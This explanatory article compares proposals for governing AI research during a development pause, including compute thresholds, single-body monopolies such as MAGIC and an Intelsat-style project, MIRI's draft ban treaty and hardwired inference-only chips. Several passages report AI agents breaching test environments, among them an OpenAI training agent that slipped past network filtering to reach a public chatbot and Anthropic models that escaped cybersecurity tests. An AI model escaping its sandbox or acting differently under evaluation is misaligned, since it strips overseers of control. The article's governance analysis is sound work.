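# Governing AI research during a development pause: one authorised body or many

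## What a pause stops and what research remains

A pause on AI development is a binding or voluntary halt to building AI systems beyond a stated limit. It lasts for a fixed time or until the parties meet stated conditions. Most people who call for a pause believe that companies are advancing AI's capabilities faster than anyone is learning to control it, and they want research on control to catch up. Some of that research may need the same powerful systems whose development the pause forbids. A pause therefore leaves open who, if anyone, may continue research that the rules close to everybody else.

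Restricted research is the AI research that a pause forbids. Some proposals would give one international body exclusive research rights, meaning a legal monopoly on this work. Others would permit several supervised laboratories to do it, and some would permit nobody. An organisation with permission is called an authorised body.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as GPT-6 Astra from the American company OpenAI or Anthropic's Claude models. Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the network is given text split into short pieces called tokens and predicts each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In reinforcement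 learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as programming or searching for information, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For a network with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to pass through the network, and about four more to calculate how to change the parameters. Training a network with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine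 Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (a round figure for illustration), five months on 100,000 chips would amount to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A compute threshold is a limit on the total computation used to train a model, above which a rule forbids a run or requires approval for it. The European Union's AI Act already contains a mild version. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties but allows the run. A pause would use such a threshold to stop runs. Thresholds are appealing because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it, whereas nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. They also rely on an observed relationship between compute and ability.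 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the "scaling laws" linking computing power to general ability now have over a decade of evidence behind them. Strictly, those laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows, and the link between prediction error and what a model can do is looser.

However, a model's ability depends on more than training compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a run capped at 10²⁶ FLOP would match one that originally needed 8 × 10²⁶. Better data has a similar effect. Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which uses no training compute. Existing models, which a cap on new runs would leave in use, also speed up the research behind these improvements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates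 AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

OpenAI has suggested setting the threshold by ability instead. Its main measure would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word, together with other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Neither kind of threshold catches everything, so either would need revision as methods improve.

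### Training, capability research and deployment

People use the word "pause" for stops on different activities. A stop on large training runs prevents bigger models from being built, but researchers can still experiment with small ones and companies can still sell their existing ones. Anthropic did something like this when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. In October, more than two dozen academics, including Fithian, proposed a far more drastic version in which chip makers would produce nothing but inference-only chips for about ten years, so that people could keep using existing models but nobody could practically train new frontier ones.

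A stop on capability research goes further and covers research into methods that would make any model stronger. Much of that research can be done on modest hardware, so it is harder to detect from outside than a training run that fills a data centre. Anthropic has adopted a very narrow version of such a stop. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety.

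A stop on deployment keeps a finished model from its users. Anthropic recently held back general release of new frontier models while leaving earlier ones on sale. A deployment stop protects the public from misuse of the model, but it does little about accidents inside the laboratory, where a developer may run a new system for months before anyone outside sees it.

An accident of that sort led to OpenAI's pause of September 2026, its second in three months. On 20 September an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) was doing a search exercise during training. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation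 of top AI models*. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 北京商报. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic's summer pause was even more limited. In July and August the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and suspended non-essential training. Both companies stopped selected internal work for a short time and decided for themselves when to resume.

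### Safety research that needs powerful models

Safety research is work on making AI systems understandable, controllable and aligned with what people intend. Most advocates of a pause exempt it, because stopping it too would leave people as ignorant at the end of the pause as at the start. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, argued in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that a slowdown should give people time to set up independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, joint monitoring of incidents and checks against covert development.

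Much of this research needs no new training run. Researchers can examine the internal workings of an existing model, or test whether it behaves differently when it appears to detect an evaluation. But some questions depend on how capable the model is. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. If weaker agents had tried and failed, OpenAI would have learned little about what stronger ones could do.

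The same reasoning may apply to deception, or to methods for supervising a system that outperforms its supervisors. If a problem first appears in models beyond the line, nobody can observe it directly until somebody crosses the line. It is uncertain how often that will happen, and much of the disagreement over authorised bodies depends on the answer. If researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, a pause that authorises nobody slows safety research only a little. If they cannot, such a pause may last a long time and end without the knowledge needed to end it safely. Opponents of any exemption raise the serious objection that training a stronger model to study it creates the very thing the pause was meant to prevent, and that someone could steal the model or it could escape. A technique for steering models can also make them more useful, and so more attractive to build.

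Someone therefore has to decide whether anybody may train models beyond the line, and who may work with the most capable ones that already exist. If developers decide, each company writes its own exemption. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, objects to Anthropic's 14-day rule on this ground, because the company itself draws the boundary between capability work and safety work. Any arrangement that permits some research and forbids the rest faces the problem of where that boundary could lie and how outsiders could check it.

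### Two questions about permission

People who argue about "centralising" AI research often conflate the number of bodies that may do restricted research with the number of parties that decide whether to permit it. A party here is any government, company or office whose consent counts separately. The two numbers can vary independently, since a single laboratory could need permission from twenty governments.

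The proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 both assume several laboratories, but they differ on who decides. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block their training or release. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on common limits. Diario TI noted that OpenAI's essay assigns no specific role to governments. Neither company proposes a general pause, but both ideas fit the lower row of the table, and a pause could use either one.

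| | One party decides on permission | Several parties decide on permission |
|---|---|---|
| **One body does restricted research** | A national laboratory whose projects need only its own government's approval | An international laboratory that member states govern jointly, as European states govern the physics centre CERN |
| **Several bodies do restricted research** | Private laboratories under a single national regulator, close to Anthropic's proposal for American law | Laboratories that set common limits by agreement, close to OpenAI's proposal |

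The table omits a pause that authorises no one to do the research, because there is no organisation to list. Such a pause still needs someone to rule on borderline cases and decide when the ban ends.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No binding pause on advanced AI development exists. The best-known call for one is an open letter of March 2023, which had more than 1,000 signatories by Nautilus's count. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training "systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to spend the time on shared safety protocols. It did not ask them to pause other AI research. The laboratories kept training. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025, set a higher capability threshold and no end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence,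 meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The pause proposed in 2023 would have expired with time, but ending the prohibition proposed in 2025 would require deciding who judges whether its conditions have been met.

The companies have moved closer to these demands without accepting them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first and developers can build it safely. He still wants a slowdown, including a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that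 Anthropic's self-imposed wait of 14 days is far too short, and he wants development to stop. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a laboratory that stops alone cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped too. Outsiders have the same difficulty. As techtrenches.dev pointed out, no one outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, so the delay rests on the company's word, although Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

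The US government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump rejected the September 2026 calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. President Xi took a friendlier tone there, telling Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported from the Chinese state news agency. But this call for coordination on safety did not commit China to any limit on training. According to Nautilus, both governments have declined to slow AI through regulation.

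In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "AI Dialogue". Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, but Bessent said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. An incident channel and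 shared test methods could become useful parts of a verified pause, but neither limits what anyone may build.

A stricter course has some support in the US Congress. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 2 December Sanders also asked the Senate for a pause on advanced AI development. Amodei's alternative would let the government temporarily halt development that it judged unsafe. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could pass AI legislation but that the White House may not welcome it.

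## Giving one body exclusive research rights

A legal monopoly on restricted research bans it for everyone except one organisation. The idea predates modern AI. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed dangerous atomic work under a single international authority. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early proposal of this kind for AI, would make MAGIC the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work. Later proposals keep some form of monopoly but change who holds it and what it is for.

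The case for MAGIC starts from the risk that a model becomes dangerous during training, before an auditor can test the finished version. Somebody therefore has to watch the training and be able to abort it. The proposal concludes that this requires one central facility and a ban everywhere else. That last step is less secure than the rest, because inspectors could work in several facilities, with the power to stop a run in each. The argument therefore supports constant oversight more clearly than it supports a monopoly.

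### The ban and its threshold

MAGIC would rest on a treaty in which governments agree to forbid training runs above a set amount of compute outside the consortium. They would order cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to block such runs, and would check each other's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new monitoring inside each country, because cloud providers already track how much computing their customers use. That is plausible for developers who rent their chips, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to block the run.

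To make the ban last, members would also have to control hardware. They could list advanced chips in a central directory, and would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a leading model. The proposal predicted that this number would grow as chips became cheaper and investment rose, making the ban harder to enforce.

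The paper suggests two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, national authorities would require closer monitoring, reporting and regular audits. Above the higher one, they would prohibit training by default. The paper proposes 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban, which it considered appropriate for the frontier models of 2023. That is now far too low. The European Union presumes systemic risk starting at ten times that figure, and the illustrative run of five months on 100,000 chips would use about 1,300 times the proposed threshold. A government that adopted the 2023 number today would have to decide what to do about the many models above it that people already use.

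Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so the proposal would lower the compute threshold over time. If the compute needed halved every year, the threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years. Each reduction brings smaller developers under the ban and makes violations harder to detect.

MAGIC itself would face no fixed ceiling. Some other plans include one. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, but nobody at all could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sorts systems by risk instead:

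- Low-risk AI needs no internationally coordinated regulation.
- Higher-risk AI needs a licence under common safety standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

A ceiling limits the damage the authorised body's mistakes can do, but it also prevents the body from studying problems that first appear above the ceiling.

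The proposals also differ on who would enforce the ban. In the original paper, member states do it. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives MAGIC a much larger role. MAGIC would implement the compute cap and either regulate developers working between a lower "danger threshold" and the cap or certify other regulators to do so. It would also maintain an emergency system, which Miotti calls a "kill switch". Regulators would monitor AI development for signs of catastrophic risk, alert MAGIC and other officials, and then halt training or withdraw a model from use. Regular drills would measure how long each step took. This arrangement would be quick in an emergency, but would make one organisation responsible both for the most dangerous research and for policing its potential competitors.

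### The laboratory and its staff

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to outside networks. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would control entry, and scientists would work in separate compartments so that few people saw the whole project. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

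They cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. By their account it stayed secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. However, it is a poor precedent for MAGIC's main security problem, which is keeping its work from rival states. The project kept its work from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence.

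MAGIC would select staff based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. Recruits would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would sign confidentiality agreements enforced by the threat of prison and agree not to work on similar projects after they left. Since the treaty would outlaw advanced AI work everywhere else, a scientist who resigned could hardly continue in the field. Unique equipment and generous funding might still attract leading researchers, but the terms are hard for people who can currently choose between several employers.

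The authors admit that inclusion conflicts with security, because a laboratory with staff from many countries gives those countries more reason to trust it but also gives spies more ways in. The authors would invite as many states as possible to join the ban but give few people access to the most advanced research. States without access would still benefit economically and be safer. However, they would have to accept the findings of a laboratory they could not see into, after giving up the right to do the research themselves. The authors do not address whether governments would agree to this. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first pass national bans, which could then grow into a treaty.

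The authors also concede that centralising safety work and suppressing it elsewhere could be inefficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Researchers could also stay where they are, because much of the work can be done remotely. The network would replace the single research body, but a single authority could still oversee it, with some loss of security and control.

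### The order of research

MAGIC's mandate would be to build AI as safely as possible rather than as quickly as possible. Researchers would begin with models at about the level of the largest in 2023, such as GPT-4. They would look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known limits, instead of training something bigger. Their first target would be a provably safe system that matched existing models. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the systems more capable, and if they failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

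Applications would follow a similar order. The consortium would first build narrow systems for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. It would build powerful general-purpose systems only once its methods seemed safe enough.

This caution slows research, a drawback the paper calls a "safety tax". A system with internet access and more computing power is more useful but less safe, so the less safe product tends to win in a competitive market. As a monopoly, MAGIC would have no competitors and could work slowly, as long as the ban held. If a country outside the treaty kept training banned systems, MAGIC's members would face the same pressure that companies face now.

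The first step may not be achievable. The MAGIC proposal concedes that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures, but points to theoretical possibilities such as "cognitive emulation", which would imitate human-like processes so that people could predict a system's limits. If nobody can supply the required proof, MAGIC never gets past models of GPT-4's level, and the ban on everyone else continues indefinitely. If a method works on weaker models but fails on stronger ones, slow expansion would at least help researchers notice the failure early.

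### Release of results and sharing of benefits

The MAGIC paper describes a safety method that could also make AI more powerful. Researchers might learn to get the same ability from a smaller "black box", a network whose internal workings people do not understand. The smaller network would be easier to control, but applying the method to the largest existing networks could greatly increase their abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research thoroughly before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries. A 2023 opinion article in TIME, which presented the plan to a general audience, was stricter and said that MAGIC would share breakthroughs only after proving them safe. It compared this with research on lethal pathogens, which governments ban or confine to high-security laboratories.

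Vetting protects the ban, because a leaked improvement in efficiency would let others build more capable systems while staying below the threshold. It also makes MAGIC's claims harder to test. Outside scientists cannot reproduce results they are not allowed to read, so MAGIC's own researchers would have to find any errors. The paper proposes a partial remedy, a "compute bank" that would let outside researchers use computing power remotely while the operators monitored their work. They could, for example, study the inner workings of models or look for mathematical proofs that a system stays within limits.

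Member states would share the benefits. The authors expect scientific and medical discoveries to come first, and these are easy to share because another country can use a discovery at almost no extra cost. If general-purpose systems later automated much of the economy, members would have to divide large profits, which would be much harder to negotiate. The paper promises an equitable mechanism but gives no formula for it and no voting rule for the consortium.

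### A Narrow Path and its laboratory GUARD

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, proposes a long pause before any attempt to build transformative AI. It aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years and has three phases. In the first, individual countries pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. In the second, international institutions keep these restrictions from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret work by others. In the third, scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control, including reliable ways to measure intelligence and engineering methods that make systems safe by design.

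The plan's joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would come in the international phase, after national restrictions. Like MAGIC, it would work alongside a ban on competitors. When the plan appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, which might make it more productive and more acceptable to industry. This would bring in money, but a laboratory that depends on subscribers has an incentive to release models early, which is an incentive a monopoly is supposed to remove.

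*A Narrow Path* also goes beyond restricting large training runs by proposing a rule against AI systems that improve other AI systems. To keep the rule narrow, the plan applies it only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. Another reader pointed out that this describes nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. The rule would close a gap in compute thresholds, but governments would have to check how people use AI in ordinary research.

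### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a temporary monopoly with a different purpose. An international project would hold it in order to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, rather than to wait out a pause. The monopoly would give the project enough of a lead to slow down or stop for a few months at dangerous moments, especially if AI began to improve itself very quickly. MacAskill would even fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he values control over when development stops and starts more than delay.

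He models the body on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a shared satellite network. The founding members would include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Large companies could also buy shares.

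Voting power would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15% between them. All countries that respected the project's limits would share 10%, half of it in equal portions and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Major decisions include which principles the AI is trained to follow and whether to deploy a model or release its weights (the learned values of its parameters). The draft treaty in the appendix of the Forethought proposal requires two thirds of the votes but not the separate agreement of the founding members.

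This difference could decide whether the United States needs anyone's consent to make major decisions. If companies bought the whole 23% and only equity held by countries counted in a vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 67.5%, and could pass major decisions by itself under the draft treaty. Under the main proposal's rule, it would still need the votes of five other founding members. Neither version lists starting a larger training run as a major decision, although adopting the safety policy that governs development would require a two-thirds vote.

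Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, and lets the organisation change it as algorithms improve. It permits some outside runs above the limit if the developer gets the project's approval and accepts oversight to verify that the model is not becoming able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

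The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development, so it would not need to build a new laboratory. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founding members. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Encryption would protect stored weights better than weights in use, since a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model.

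Members would have to replace this interim treaty with a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill supports the idea only tentatively. He worries that an international project would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development, and he expects many of the details he proposes to be wrong.

### Joint laboratories without a monopoly

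The label "CERN for AI", often given to proposals of this kind, is misleading if it suggests a monopoly. CERN controls access to its own Large Hadron Collider, but no treaty forbids other countries from building colliders, and the United States operated a large one, the Tevatron, until 2011. CERN is dominant because its equipment is enormously expensive. Several companies can already afford the equipment for AI research, so a joint laboratory would have exclusive rights only if governments banned others from doing that research.

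RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of such a laboratory. It distinguished five concepts and proposed assessing them with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that considers existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. Exclusive research rights would remove a joint laboratory's legal rivals and newcomers, whereas without those rights it would have to compete with private developers for chips and staff.

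Several plans accept that competition. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* recommends a European laboratory that would pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI at once, with €30–35 billion for computing over three years. The laboratory would help Europe build its own frontier models and support new technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that would pool resources to preserve their sovereignty and gain more influence over AI. It expects them to win customers by offering reliable systems and strong data protection, which assumes a market with other suppliers. By contrast, Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* uses "CERN for AI" to mean a merger of frontier efforts into a single secure project.

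During a pause, the ban would apply to a European-style laboratory just as it would to private companies, unless the treaty named the laboratory as an authorised body. The treaty could also authorise others. The table compares this kind of laboratory with the three monopoly proposals.

| Proposal | Scope of the monopoly | Who governs | Where the work is done | What ends the monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
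| **MAGIC** (2023) | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a threshold that falls over time | Member states under a treaty, with no stated voting rule | One secure facility in a neutral country; as a fallback, fewer than ten coordinated laboratories | No end date; proof of safety allows MAGIC itself to advance |
| **GUARD** (2024) | The most advanced AI, with a ban on competitors | International institutions that follow national restrictions | A joint international laboratory | No fixed end; the plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years |
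| **Intelsat for AGI** (2026) | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, except for runs that the project approves | Member countries, with 52% of votes for the United States and a higher bar for major decisions | Contracted companies, with data centres in the founding countries | A permanent agreement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |
| **European CERN for AI** | None | European institutions and participating states | A joint European laboratory alongside private developers | Not applicable |

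## Spreading research over several bodies, or allowing none

A research monopoly would end competition between laboratories, but one organisation would still build systems that nobody yet knows how to control. People who find that too dangerous want to ban the work for everyone. Others object to the monopoly itself and want to let several laboratories continue under a treaty, mutual inspection or rules that companies set for themselves.

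### A ban with no authorised body

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban large training runs by governments and companies alike, and would not set up an international laboratory to continue them. The team's reason is that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and an international body would know no more than a company does. Giving that body a monopoly would allow its researchers more time, but a mistake would be just as serious.

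The treaty sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs advance approval and supervision.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the treaty's agency grants an exemption.
- A model that existed before the treaty may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not cross the lower threshold by accident. The separate limit on further training addresses the 50 to 100 models that exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights that no government can recall, but governments can still stop people from making the models much stronger.

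Before a medium-sized run, a developer must give the agency, the Coalition Technical Body, access to all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the data centre, then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and can order a halt if the model shows worrying abilities.

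The United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council could act only when its members agreed, and each member could veto the agency's decisions. Other countries that join would therefore accept limits set by the United States and China. If waiting would be dangerous, the agency's director could change the thresholds alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

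The draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Single inventions can bring sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The treaty would therefore restrict work on better general training methods, training across scattered small sites, and better AI chips. The agency would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

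Despite the ban, the agency can permit some research above the line. It leads research on verification technology, such as ways to monitor what chips are doing. It may also exempt safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else its director considers safe. An exemption can cover a run above 10²⁴ FLOP if the agency supervises it, but either the United States or China could veto any exemption. The treaty therefore names no authorised body but creates an office that could authorise one. If the director granted exemptions often, the ban would become a licensing system that two governments control.

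Scher and colleagues think that the halt might need to last for decades. They accept that halting would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and granting governments surveillance powers they could abuse. They object to the suggestion that AI could shorten the halt by doing the alignment research itself, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and building stronger ones brings back the danger. This is a good argument against training new models to do alignment research, but it applies less to existing models.

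The treaty concentrates on training and leaves inference largely alone because, as Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve nearly twice as fast with AI help weakens that assumption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must also control how people run them, which would require more intrusive checks.

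### A small network of independent laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2023 that a small network of independent laboratories should do this work under joint rules. The case for a network is that it has no single point of failure. If one laboratory lost control of a system, or came to serve one government, the others would have the knowledge to notice and respond. They could also repeat each other's experiments, whereas outsiders could not repeat MAGIC's because its results would be secret.

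However, every additional laboratory is another place from which someone could steal a model. If each of five laboratories had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. Strict joint rules might lower the risk at each site, but they would make the laboratories less independent. A central office that approved every experiment would make the network similar to MAGIC's fallback, in which fewer than ten laboratories coordinate their work. If each laboratory could approve its own experiments, a careless laboratory could endanger the others.

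Bengio has since supported a more competitive kind of cooperation. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. That November, with 28 others, he co-wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint, which calls on middle-sized economies to build frontier models together. He may still favour a network, since a shared laboratory could belong to one. But the blueprint is a plan for catching up with the leading developers, whereas a network working under a pause would need permission to continue past the point where everyone else had stopped.

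### Research sites under a hardwired pause

The ten-year "hardwired" pause that academics proposed in October 2026 would rely on controlling hardware. Training, unlike inference, has to store intermediate results and overwrite the network's parameters, and inference-only chips restrict the operations needed to do this. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also configure the chips to run only approved models.

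Some chips go further and fix one model's weights permanently in the silicon. The Toronto company Taalas sells one, the HC1, which contains a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had independently tested these figures when AI Central's *Hardwired* described them. The HC1 still has some ordinary memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so fixing the weights does not prevent every change. The model is also small by current standards, and a network with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips at the same density.

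Inference-only chips sell poorly while developers keep replacing their models, because a new model makes the old chip obsolete. A pause would remove that problem. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, expect production of these chips to increase while governments phase out the older chips that can train models. Until the older chips are gone, inspectors would have to find and register nearly all of them and check that nobody was using them for training.

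The pause might last a decade or more, but its length depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite continued for ten years, a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about two. Progress would probably slow, since researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Reinforcement learning is another weak point because much of it consists of the model generating attempts, which is inference. An evader could run that part on inference-only chips and use a smaller hidden stock of older chips to update the parameters.

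Some research would continue at what the three authors call "internationally governed scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for workloads they declared in advance and carried out openly. Permission would thus depend on the experiment and the place. A university, a company and a government institute could take turns on the same machines, much as astronomers do with a shared telescope.

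Eichengreen and colleagues devote one sentence of their article to the preserves and do not specify who would choose between applications or how large a run could be, though both matter a great deal. A preserve with enough chips to train a frontier model would be a tempting target for a government that wanted to leave the agreement. Openness also carries a risk, because everybody could copy an experiment that revealed a cheaper way to train.

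The paper also warns that if only approved models can run on new chips and nobody may train a competitor, the companies that own those models become privileged monopolists unless regulators limit their prices and conduct. A pause can therefore create a commercial monopoly even if it gives nobody exclusive research rights.

### Parallel projects that inspect each other

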